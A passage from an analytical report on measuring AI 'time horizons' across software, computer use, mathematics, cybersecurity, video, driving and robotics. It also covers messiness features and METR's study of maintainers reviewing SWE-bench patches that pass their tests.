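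Similar doubling times don't guarantee similar gains in ability, because doubling the task length adds more difficulty in some domains than in others. On LiveCodeBench, success fell very steeply from easy to hard problems. For the slope to match the one on METR's own tasks, the hard problems would have to take people about 40 times as long as the easy ones, but in the study's data they take only five times as long. If those times are right, each doubling on LiveCodeBench adds about 2.3 times as much difficulty as a doubling on METR's suite. A model whose log-odds of success improved by the same amount on both would gain less than half as many doublings on LiveCodeBench.

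### Why video gave no horizon

METR dropped a benchmark from its main analysis if most models had slopes below 0.25, which means that doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. This rule excluded Video-MME, on which Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline to 50% would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, although the benchmark's longest videos last an hour.

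One possible explanation was that long videos contain long irrelevant stretches. METR checked this with CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video needed to answer its questions. It ran a small OpenAI model on 3,000 questions, and the success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points each time the relevant footage doubled, a change too small to distinguish from zero. On another benchmark, agents usually did worse on clips of 8 to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 to 60 seconds.

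METR suspects that longer videos don't require more steps, because the questions stay about equally long and refer to a few moments in the footage. People can also skip through an hour-long video and answer in minutes. Video length is therefore a poor estimate of human time, and METR could not find timings of people answering the questions. The result rules out measuring a horizon in minutes of footage, but it doesn't show whether human times would predict which questions models get wrong.

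On GPQA Diamond, human time predicted the failures of GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, but hardly predicted those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did nearly as well on long questions as on short ones. Once a model answers almost every question correctly, its remaining mistakes may come from odd or faulty questions. The curve then no longer has a meaningful 50% point, so science questions of this kind can't be used to estimate a time horizon for the models of late 2026.

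### Computer use since 2025

The levels from 2025 are out of date. Ho expected agents to score more than 85% on OSWorld by the end of that year. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a revised version by mid-2026. According to Epoch AI, a model with such a score can do simple jobs in common open-source programs, such as adding page numbers to a document.

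XLANG Lab, which created OSWorld, therefore built a harder successor with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read a guide, find the right amounts in messy receipts, compare them with bank records, react to an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Opus 4.8 had the best result in June 2026, finishing 20.6% of the tasks.

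If every task took the median time, METR's shortcut converts 83.5% on the old tasks to a horizon of about 17 minutes and 20.6% on the new ones to about 20 minutes. Fitting a single curve to both scores, instead of assuming the slope, gives a slope of 0.57 and a horizon of about 19 minutes. This slope is close to METR's assumed 0.6, which is some evidence that human time predicts difficulty in computer use about as well as in software, at least for tasks that take between two minutes and an hour and a half.

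The computer-use horizon rose tenfold, from 109 seconds in spring 2025 to 19 minutes in June 2026, doubling about every four months. Software horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so the gap did not close. Opus 4.6 had a software horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, 38 times the 19-minute computer-use horizon of a later related model. Computer use also stayed about two years behind software. Software horizons had passed 19 minutes around the middle of 2024, between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 (8.6 minutes) and o1 (39 minutes).

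This estimate is rough for several reasons. Epoch AI found that a July 2025 update to OSWorld changed most of the instructions, so part of the improvement may come from clearer tasks. Success rates within the new suite also fit the curve less well. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.7 had a horizon of 17 minutes and should have finished nearly 40% of half-hour tasks, but it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished only 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes, and neither finished any above 163 minutes. Finally, if computer use has a flat stretch like the one Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes in software, the tenfold increase may have required only a modest gain in ability.

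The reasons for failure have changed more than the gap has. In the original OSWorld study, more than 75% of a sample of failures involved clicking in the wrong place. METR doubted that this was the whole explanation, because agents did equally badly on WebArena, where they could read a page's structure as text. XLANG Lab reports that agents now handle clicking and basic coding well, but lose track of constraints, miss information that arrives during the task, make guesses when they should ask questions, and skip the final check. They spend less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

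GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on the new tasks writing code or handling files directly, so the test partly measures programming. This makes it harder to treat computer use as a separate visual ability that models lack. Agents that can work through a 12-hour software task can evidently keep track of a long job in some settings. In XLANG Lab's tasks, part of the necessary information is hidden in old records and messages, whereas METR's tasks are mostly self-contained. That difference may matter more than having to work through a screen.

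### A reported 73%

In late August 2026, Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, reported a much higher score of 73% for Sai, an agent from the company Simular, ahead of 62.57% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Cross takes this to mean that Sai could handle about three-quarters of the tasks without human help.

That reading is correct only if the 73% refers to finished tasks. OSWorld 2.0 divides each task into about 27 checkpoints and also gives a partial score for the share that an agent passes. In June, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% but finished only 13% of the tasks. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* charts finished tasks, while Yutori, which makes such agents, gives partial scores in its *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026).

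If Sai finished 73% of the tasks, its horizon is about five hours. If 73% is a partial score and Sai finished, say, 40%, its horizon is about one hour. The 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues found for software in November is about five times the first estimate and 27 times the second. The 73% is more likely a partial score, because finishing that many tasks would mean more than tripling the best result in two months.

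The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% on a set of interactive puzzle games with a standard set-up meant to treat all companies' models alike, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own set-up. Nobody has published a horizon for these games, and METR's shortcut would not give a useful one, because at a slope of 0.6 the two scores would produce horizons that differ by a factor of about 1,600.

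### Mathematics and cybersecurity

Time horizons in mathematics have stayed close to those in software. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) uses data from Project Euler, a website that publishes problems requiring both mathematics and programming and records how soon its members solve them. Holmes and Schmitt analysed 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 recent problems. In April 2026 the strongest systems had 50% horizons of 2.5 to 4.3 hours, and the best horizon had been doubling about every 75 days.

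Those hours are based on unusually fast solvers. The site starts its clock when it publishes a problem, so a slow time may only mean that someone started late. Holmes and Schmitt used the geometric mean of the five fastest times because those solvers probably began at once. This choice of reference worker could explain the whole difference between the two domains. If a typical strong solver needs three times as long, the same results would give horizons of 7.5 to 13 hours, about level with Opus 4.6's 12 hours on software.

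Holmes and Schmitt also tested a suggestion by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that machine effort grows faster than human effort as problems get harder. They measured machine effort by the amount of text a model generates per correct answer. For GPT-5.4, a problem that took people twice as long required only about 1.6 times as much text, and 20 of 25 systems showed the same pattern. The test included only problems that a system solved at least half the time, so it can't show what happens at the limit of a model's ability.

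Two groups have measured horizons in cybersecurity using their own tasks and timings. One of them, the AI security firm Lyptus Research, worked with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours, and that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Each model could process up to two million tokens (word fragments) per task. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the same research, giving GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens on the tasks it had failed raised its horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. The increase equals about ten months of progress at the measured rate, though some of it may come from the second try.

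The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an 80% threshold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and had revised it to 4.7 months by February 2026. For software, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data at the same threshold. This is close to the revised cyber estimate, but the two are only partly independent because METR's suite also contains security contests.

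By May 2026 AISI's tasks had become too easy. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more in every run, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them in every run. Without the token limit, AISI could not calculate a horizon. It now also uses simulated company networks, where an attack takes dozens of steps. Mythos Preview completed one such attack in six of ten attempts and another in three of ten, although nobody was defending either network.

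### Answers without written reasoning, and very long texts

Horizons can differ greatly even for one model in one subject. Ryan Greenblatt estimated in late 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes on fairly easy mathematics problems when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Horizons measured this way had been doubling about every nine months. An AI model estimated the human times, so the 3.5-minute figure is rough, but it is about 80 times shorter than the same model's software horizon, which METR measured while letting the model reason and use tools.

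With reading, by contrast, Ho points out that AI systems can quickly retrieve information from texts that would take most people days to read. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read a 750,000-word text, while a model can process it in seconds or minutes. If reading time counted as task length, a model that found the right passage in half of its attempts would have a 50-hour time horizon.

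METR does not count such divisible searches as long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes how much text a model can take in at once, which is a property of the model, from how many decisions a job requires in sequence, which is a property of the task. This distinction leads to the same result as METR's rule. Finding one fact in a huge archive takes a lot of reading but few decisions that depend on earlier ones. A historian who reads the same archive to work out why a government fell also spends days on it, but has to keep revising her account as she reads. Human reading time is the same for both tasks, so it would not distinguish them.

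### One number for one system

Claude Opus 4.6 has measured or closely related time horizons in four domains. Its horizon is about 12 hours on software and 3.2 hours on cybersecurity. For mathematics, 3 hours is a reasonable estimate within Holmes and Schmitt's range for the strongest systems. For computer use, the table uses the 17 minutes calculated for its successor, Opus 4.7, which is probably too high for Opus 4.6. The table combines these four figures in different ways, using geometric means for the weighted results.

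| Way of combining the four horizons | Result |
|---|---|
| Weakest domain | 17 min |
| 70% computer use, 10% each of the others | 40 min |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 2 h 23 min |
| Ordinary average | 4 h 37 min |
| 70% software, 10% each of the others | 6 h 17 min |
| Strongest domain | 12 h |

The highest result is 42 times the lowest. Adding long texts as a fifth domain, with a horizon of 50 hours, widens the range to about 176-fold. It also raises the ordinary average to 13 hours 42 minutes, longer than the software horizon, even though the model is no better at software, mathematics, security or computer use.

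A company with many separate jobs in each domain could reasonably combine the domains' figures, weighted by how much of its work falls in each, though it would learn more from separate figures. When a single job needs several skills, the model's weakest skill matters most. With a slope of 0.6, Opus 4.6 would complete a five-hour software task about 68% of the time. If 20 minutes of those five hours were computer work like that in OSWorld 2.0, and the two parts succeeded or failed independently, the success rate would drop to about 32%.

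An average also depends on which domains it includes. Ho cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that applies the horizon method to chess. It would give the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, and modern chess programs horizons of decades. The calculation relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and thinking time, but the choice of domain matters even without it. Programs surpassed the best human players at chess in 1997 and at Go only in 2016, although the two games look far more alike than programming and office work do.

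### Shared growth and separate levels

Horizons in software, mathematics, cybersecurity and computer use have all doubled every few months, and computer use has stayed about two years behind software. This is the best evidence for a common factor, since a general improvement in models, from more computing power and better training, would produce this pattern. If so, computer use lies on the same scale as software at a lower level, and forecasters can add the two-year delay to a software forecast to predict it.

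But as with the Epoch index, agreement across years could come from separate abilities improving in parallel. Comparing models released at about the same time is a better test. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above its cybersecurity trend. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's software data shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4 months, although METR's suite could no longer reliably measure a model that strong. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen security benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

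Models released around the same time also differ within computer use. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 had a higher partial score than Opus 4.7 on tasks that require visual precision (51.2% to 43.9%) but a lower one on tasks that require asking the user (43.1% to 52.0%). Their overall partial scores were almost equal. A single ability number could represent either model's overall level, but not these differences.

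The domains studied so far probably make AI progress look more uniform than it is, because researchers tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out. On its page of current horizons, METR writes that it expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A horizon quoted without its domain is therefore a poor guide to what a system can do, even if horizons grow at similar rates in different domains.

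If computer use stays two years behind software, its best horizon should reach 12 hours in early 2028. But if Sai finished 73% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, computer use had reached five hours by August 2026, nine months after Opus 4.5 did so in software. The delay would then have shrunk by more than half, and a forecast based on a constant two-year delay would already be wrong. Simular could settle this by publishing the number of tasks that Sai finished.

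## Physical tasks: why human time fits robots and cars poorly

METR's 2025 comparison of domains also included self-driving cars and simulated robot arms. Such work can be measured in minutes, but human completion time is a much poorer guide to difficulty there than in software. For example, robots already unload heavy boxes in warehouses but still struggle to lace a shoe.

### Minutes of driving

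The driving data come from Tesla's Full Self-Driving, software that drives the car while a person stays ready to take over. METR started from the average distance between disengagements, when the person takes over from the software. A website collects these figures from surveys and two tracking apps. METR left out software versions with few recorded miles, gave city and highway miles equal weight, and converted miles to minutes by assuming 30 miles an hour in the city and 60 on the highway. It counted an hour without a disengagement as success at a one-hour task.

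METR also assumed that the risk of a disengagement is the same in every minute, like the constant failure rate that Ord first proposed for AI agents. The 50% horizon is then the average time between disengagements multiplied by ln 2, or about 0.69.

Suppose a car averages 60 miles between disengagements, 30 in the city and 30 on the highway. The city miles take 60 minutes and the highway miles take 30, so the car averages 90 minutes between disengagements and its 50% horizon is about 62 minutes.

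In the study's preliminary results, Tesla's horizon was in roughly the same range as the software horizon of the time, about an hour and a half, but it was growing far more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes five and a half years, compared with just over a year if horizons double every four months.

METR doubts that Tesla has the best self-driving system. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead, but it doesn't publish the necessary data. Since 2017 it has claimed thousands of miles between interventions, but it hasn't made clear what counts as an intervention. If the claim is taken at face value, 2,000 miles of city driving between interventions would mean a horizon of about 46 hours. Tesla's figures may also overstate how well its system drives, since owners may switch it on only where they expect it to work well.

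Even with perfect data, converting the distance between disengagements to human time would add no information. A person and a self-driving car take equally long to drive the same road, so the converted time depends on the assumed speed. If city traffic moved at 20 miles an hour instead of 30, the horizon of the car in the example would be 50% longer, with the same number of disengagements per mile.

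This horizon also cannot be measured for human drivers, because they have nobody to hand control to. Human drivers and self-driving cars could be compared by crashes per mile, since both crash.

For the robot arms, METR used RLBench, a benchmark of simulated manipulation, and took the length of the demonstration supplied with each of 18 tasks as the human time for that task. METR's written findings include no separate horizon or growth rate for these tasks. METR could not test whether robots fail more often on longer tasks because it lacked success rates for individual tasks, which it listed among the data it still wanted. There is reason to doubt that they do, because the length of a demonstration depends partly on how fast the arm moves and how far apart the objects are.

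### Work without a natural end

A software task ends when the program works, but driving and sorting continue for as long as someone wants, so their length in hours is arbitrary.

In May 2026 a human intern and a humanoid robot from the company Figure AI spent ten hours sorting parcels. Digital Today reports that the intern handled 12,924 packages and the robot 12,732, averaging 2.79 and 2.83 seconds per package, respectively. Under METR's rule for work that splits into independent pieces, this was a three-second task done nearly 13,000 times, not a ten-hour task in the sense used for software. A long drive also splits into short ones, since drivers could take over from one another along the way.

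The remaining measure is the time between failures, which depends on what counts as a failure. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robots' abilities for Epoch AI, describes a robot from DYNA Robotics that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours. It worked at about 60% of human speed, with 99.4% success and no human intervention. By those figures, a person would take about a minute per napkin. If every badly folded napkin counts as a failure, the robot has an even chance of folding 115 napkins without a failure, which would take a person about two hours. If only interventions count, the robot did more than 14 hours of human work in the same run without a failure.

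### Shoelaces and boxes

Suppose a person ties a shoelace in five seconds and carries forty boxes from a van into a building in an hour. The boxes take 720 times as long, which is 9.5 doublings. If the slope of 0.6 that METR found on its own tasks also applied here, a robot that succeeds at carrying the boxes half the time would tie the lace 99.7% of the time.

In practice, robots are better at unloading boxes than at lacing shoes. Rivière and Denain report that Boston Dynamics' Stretch robot unloads heavy cardboard boxes in commercial warehouses, apparently faster than people do. Roboticists they interviewed put the reliability of such systems above 99%. A ByteDance robot that threads laces through a shoe's eyelets succeeds 83% of the time and takes about five times as long as a person. Threading laces is not the same as tying a bow, and Stretch is a specialised machine that an employee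 has to bring into position. Even allowing for these differences, the prediction that the shoe should be easier is wrong.

Judged by human time, the boxes would still be rated harder than the lace even if the forty boxes were counted as one short task done forty times. Each box would then take 90 seconds, and if the robot succeeds on half the boxes, its predicted success rate on the lace would fall from 99.7% to 92%.

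Most of the hour is spent on walking, lifting and repetition. Parking the van twice as far away could nearly double the time, and using a trolley could cut it to a quarter, without much change in the skill required. More powerful motors can also make up for distance and weight. The winning robot at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, according to People's Daily Online's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026). That is faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds, and the previous year's winner took more than 20. AsiaOne's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026) adds that the fastest robots could not brake properly and ran into a thick mat. The same event included a cable-connecting contest. Connecting a cable takes a person seconds, but a robot has to see the socket, line up the plug and control its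 force.

Moving the forty boxes could still be very hard for a robot if the building had narrow stairs and a heavy door, even though those obstacles might add only a few minutes to the person's hour.

### Why people do difficult things in seconds

When a programmer spends an hour on a bug, most of the hour goes to deliberate work such as reading, forming a guess and testing it. Tying a lace also involves a great deal of processing, such as judging how far the lace has slipped and how hard to pull, but adults do it without deliberation. The time they take therefore measures how long the movement lasts and doesn't reflect most of that processing.

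The observation that reasoning is easy for machines and everyday movement is hard is known as Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, offered an evolutionary explanation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is recent. As a result, he wrote, "We are all prodigious olympians in perceptual and motor areas".

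Childhood practice has a similar effect. A five-year-old learning to tie laces may need three minutes where an adult needs five seconds, a difference of about five doublings. Human time is supposed to be measured on people with the relevant skill, which for laces includes nearly every adult, so the measured time is five seconds and doesn't include the years of practice. Programmers also get faster with practice, but they still have to work something out when they face a new bug.

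*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, adds an explanation based on training data: people rarely write down how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone knows how and nobody can put it into words, so models trained on text learn little about it. The company fine-tuned its robot model on household tasks that included using a key, turning a sock inside out and making a peanut butter sandwich, mostly with less than nine hours of data per task. The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average. A comparison model that had not been trained on robot data before fine-tuning completed none of the tasks. If this explanation is right, the amount of relevant robot data should predict difficulty better than human time does.

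*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks, because researchers pay attention to problems that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. They ignore the many that are easy for both, such as judging the brightness of a picture, and the many that seem hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The essay also argues that the paradox can't predict progress, since object recognition was once a standard example of a hard problem and improved dramatically around 2012. Recent progress on the household challenges was also hard to predict. Their author, the roboticist Benjie Holson, expected them to take years, but Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months.

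This criticism is persuasive against the paradox as a law, but it does not strengthen the case for human time. If tasks that were quick for people were always hard for robots, human time would still work as a measure, with shorter times indicating harder tasks. It fails if human time is only loosely related to difficulty for robots. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, calls the correlation between human and machine difficulty weak at best, which is enough to make human time a bad unit. The essay's point about selection also applies to any future robot horizon, because whoever picks the tasks can make the correlation look strong or weak.

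### What makes a physical task hard

*From Reasoning to Action* (2026) tested 18 configurations of leading AI models on ten simulated robot-arm tasks. The models put two groceries into a basket in 50% to 58% of attempts, depending on the items, but put a book into the back compartment of a desk caddy in only 7%. A person would need a few seconds for either task, and probably less time for the book.

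*Foresight* (2026) reports that a real robot arm succeeded in 50% of runs at arranging objects and 8% at a precise Lego task, with 40 runs of each. On METR's software tasks, a gap that large would correspond to a 17-fold difference in human time. But the robot's runs were the same length for both tasks, and a person might take somewhat longer on the Lego task.

Contact explains part of the difference. Rivière and Denain note that a robot can safely be ten centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. They give this as the main reason delivery robots and underwater vehicles are already in commercial use while most household robots are not. A slip also does more harm in some jobs than in others. A robot can pick up a dropped towel and try again, but it cannot repair burnt food. Human completion time doesn't reflect these differences, because a competent person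 seldom slips.

New surroundings matter even more. Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle to useful robots is transfer to objects and places that were not part of the training. When they wrote, robots had plugged cables into the front of a computer, but none had attempted to connect the cables inside a cramped case. In *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a benchmark in which a real arm moves objects between bins, swapping the side on which the camera and bin stood changed one model's completion rate by 22 percentage points, though a person would hardly notice the swap.

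A task can get harder for a robot as it gets shorter for a person. *Long-WAM* (2026) describes robots that grasp objects from a conveyor belt. As the belt sped up from 3 to 7.5 centimetres a second, the success rate of an existing system, Fast-WAM, fell from 75% to zero. A person would finish slightly earlier on the faster belt because the object arrives sooner.

### Where longer does mean harder

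Human time works better within a narrow family of tasks. For example, a robot might put away each item in a bedroom correctly 95% of the time, while a person takes 20 seconds per item. If one mistake fails the whole task, the robot would succeed 77% of the time with five items, 60% with ten and 13% with forty. Its success rate would fall to 50% at about 13.5 items, so its 50% horizon would be four and a half minutes of human time.

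The simulated arm jobs give a small example of this pattern. The models in *From Reasoning to Action* turned on a stove and put one coffee pot on it in 33% of attempts, and put two pots on it in 12%. If each pot had an independent 33% chance of success, both would succeed 11% of the time. The match is partly luck, since the one-pot job also required turning on the stove, but it is consistent with each additional object adding another chance to fail.

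*Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) gives broader evidence but doesn't isolate the effect of task length. Earlier general-purpose systems averaged 5% on six long tabletop tasks, while the best of the earlier systems averaged 48% on twelve pick-and-place tasks. The long tasks also involved soft objects and two-handed work, so their length may explain only part of the gap.

Such a horizon applies only to the room where it was measured. If the bedroom robot's success rate per item fell to 80% in an unfamiliar home, its horizon would shrink from four and a half minutes to one minute, even though a person would take just as long as before.

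For cars, METR calls the average time between failures a valid measure. On a fixed mix of roads, doubling the distance between disengagements means the driver has to take over half as often, whatever the starting distance. In software, doubling the human completion time of the tasks an AI can do does not have a constant meaning like this. Distance between disengagements works for comparing two versions of one company's system if drivers use both on similar roads and take over for similar reasons.

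### Measures that fit robots better

Rivière and Denain judge robots by their reliability, speed relative to people, cost, and how well their skills transfer to new places and objects. The table combines their findings with the results of Figure's sorting contest.

| Robot and job | Reliability | Speed relative to a person | New places and objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch, unloading boxes | over 99% | apparently faster | needs an employee to position it |
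| Figure's F.03, sorting packages | 95% in an earlier one-hour test | 99% | none shown in the earlier test |
| DYNA's robot, folding napkins | 99.4%, no interventions in 24 hours | 60% | worked in an office lobby and a car park |
| Physical Intelligence's robots, folding laundry | 95% on T-shirts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | about 20% on simple items | folded 50 new items in a new home |

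Stretch ranks first on speed and Physical Intelligence's robots rank last, but a household would have more use for Physical Intelligence's robots. A warehouse operator, who can arrange the building around the machine, would choose Stretch. Ranking by interventions per hour would favour the napkin folder, whose job is among the simplest in the table, so that measure is only useful for comparing robots that do the same work.

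Throughput, the amount of work done in a given time, can be measured for both people and robots, but the comparison depends on the period chosen. Figure's intern won the ten-hour contest by 1.5%, even with breaks. ProPakistani's *human intern beats humanoid robot at its own game* (2026) reports that he finished with blisters and a sore forearm, and cautions that one shift may not reflect a whole week. In a week at the contest speeds, a person working 40 hours would sort about 52,000 packages, while a robot station running day and night would sort about 214,000. The robot total is realistic for a station, even if not for a single robot. Asia Business Daily's *Three Shifts of Eight Hours, No Food or Sleep for 200 Hours* reports that Figure's machines sorted 250,000 packages in 200 hours, and TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* names four robots that took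 part in the first day.

Arkhangelskiy measured throughput more carefully. He timed people operating the same robot arm that the models controlled, so that differences between a hand and a gripper would not affect the comparison. The human operators averaged 10.5 seconds per operation. The best models averaged about 77 seconds, with each failure counted as four minutes. To calculate the score, human-relative throughput, he divided the human average by the model's for each of four kinds of object, then averaged the four results.

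| Model | Human-relative throughput | Finished within 30 seconds | Chance of beating a human's time | Runs ended by a safety stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPI | 13.8% | 47% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| GR00T | 13.3% | 51% | 9.5% | 4.2% |
| ACT | 10.5% | 44% | 13.4% | 2.0% |

Each of the three models comes first in at least one column. OpenPI and GR00T are too close to separate, but ACT differs from both. It is more often very quick and also more often very slow. Its rank therefore depends on whether the buyer cares more about typical speed or about delays, and a single horizon would not show that.

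The remote-control timings might also reflect how hard a task is for a robot better than ordinary human times do, because people working through a gripper lose much of the advantage of practised hands. Arkhangelskiy observes that a difficult object slows both the operator and the model, but his benchmark covers only four kinds of object, and nobody has tested the idea on a wide range of tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian see robotics as a promising field for expressing ability in an outside unit, but warn that "the best task annotation may not be human time". With their method, researchers could check which label best predicts how hard a task is for robots: human time, remote-control time, the precision required in millimetres, or the number of unfamiliar objects.

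The conveyor experiment suggests that belt speed could be one such unit. Fast-WAM's success rate falls below 50% between 3 and 7.5 centimetres a second, while Long-WAM, the newer system, still succeeds 90% of the time at the highest speed tested. Belt speed clearly separates these two systems, but it couldn't be used to rank laundry robots. Finding units for other kinds of work will require far more data than robotics studies usually collect. Most of the 13 recent papers in Arkhangelskiy's survey ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, but measuring a single success rate to within five percentage points takes about 380 trials.

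## Messy tasks: ratings, human review and work without a clear check

Human time predicts difficulty better in software than in robotics, but METR's software tasks are tidier than most software work. A program scores them, nobody interrupts, and the agent can usually undo a mistake. Kwa and colleagues use "messiness" for the features of real work that such tasks lack, and they noticed early on that these features seemed to hold agents back. Two of the tasks that were hardest for agents, relative to the time humans needed, involved guessing a hidden function when every probe counted against them. In another task, agents could read a local file that explained a programming interface, but they typically guessed how it worked and opened the file only after an error.

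### Sixteen features

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 such features. Two contractors and a researcher recorded which ones each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. The table describes eight of the features.

| Feature | What it means |
|---|---|
| Irreversible mistakes | a weak but qualified person would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the score in the first half of the work |
| Limited resource | success depends on using something that runs out, such as a fixed number of guesses |
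| Changing environment | the surroundings change in ways that matter even if the agent does nothing |
| Unclear causes | the agent can't easily tell whether its own actions produced an effect |
| Unstated requirements | a result can satisfy the written instructions and still be useless for its purpose |
| No check provided | the agent has to do real work to find out whether its answer is right |
| Opponent | another agent or program exploits weak play |
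| Real-time coordination | the agent must work with others, or run several processes, as events unfold |

Four of the others concern where the task comes from and how it works: it is an unsimplified real-life problem, the agent can't easily return to the starting state, the scoring is not fully automatic, or the scoring rules leave the agent unsure what to aim for. The last four are that the agent must seek out information, face a novel situation, modify itself, or permanently improve itself.

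A task's messiness score is the number of messiness features it has, out of 16. METR's tasks averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The score counts every feature equally, so two tasks that score 4 may share none.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone predicted. Each additional messiness feature lowered the success rate by about 8.1 percentage points, and messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained. At the slope of 0.6 used in earlier examples, success would also fall from 50% to 42% if a task took people nearly one and a half times as long, so each feature shortens the horizon by about that factor. If this continued beyond the rated tasks, going from 3.2 features to 9 would shorten the horizon by a factor of 9, and going from 3.2 to 15 would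 shorten it by a factor of 86.

The 8.1-point estimate could be too high or too low. Kwa and colleagues warn that they picked features they expected to trouble the models of the time, which exaggerates the effect. But METR's messier tasks tend to be longer, so the curve for length probably already includes some of the effect of messiness.

Progress was similar on tidy and messy tasks. When Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a less messy and a messier group, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. The messier group showed no sign of a plateau. The same gain in percentage points can correspond to slightly different gains in horizon. At a slope of 0.6, a rise from 10% to 50% corresponds to 3.7 doublings of the horizon, while a rise from 40% to 80% corresponds to 3.0.

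This is good evidence that the growth in horizons was not confined to the tidiest tasks in the suite. It is weak evidence about writing a research paper, because even the messiest rated task has fewer messy features than the tidiest version of that job. Messy features may also hurt performance more in combination than separately. An agent with a reliable check may catch an irreversible mistake in time, and an agent without one can still recover if its mistakes are reversible. But an agent that has no reliable check and can make irreversible mistakes may discover an error only when it is too late to fix. METR's tasks seldom combine many messy features, so they can't show how large such effects are.

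The result is also old, since it covers models only up to o3. The acceleration Epoch AI measured was in work that is easy to check, so progress on messier work may not have kept pace since then.

### Maintainers as judges

A change to a program can pass its tests and still be hard to read, break something the tests don't cover, or leave part of the original problem unsolved. In 2025, METR first compared test results with "holistic" grading, in which a person reviews the whole change. Its staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks, for which the human solutions changed more than 500 lines of code on average.

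A larger study followed, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it. Four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The models ranged from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and included GPT-5. The jobs were small, with human solutions averaging about 17 lines.

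The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats 68% as the highest score to expect from such reviewers and divides the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

The five models passed the tests in 265 of 475 attempts, or 56%. The maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate was about 32%, which is 24 percentage points lower. Without the adjustment, it was about 21%, or 35 points lower. METR summarises the adjusted result as showing that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass.

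Many rejected changes were poorly written, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's style rules, but others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem. METR repeated the analysis with a looser standard, counting any change that a maintainer judged to be more than 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores, so excessive strictness about style doesn't explain the whole gap.

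The study's design favoured the models in some ways and people in others. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which the agents had not been asked to write. But the maintainers may have recognised some of the human-written changes, since their projects already contained them. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. A software engineer who reviewed METR's research on the blog emptysqua.re makes the same point by asking readers how often their own changes are accepted on the first try.

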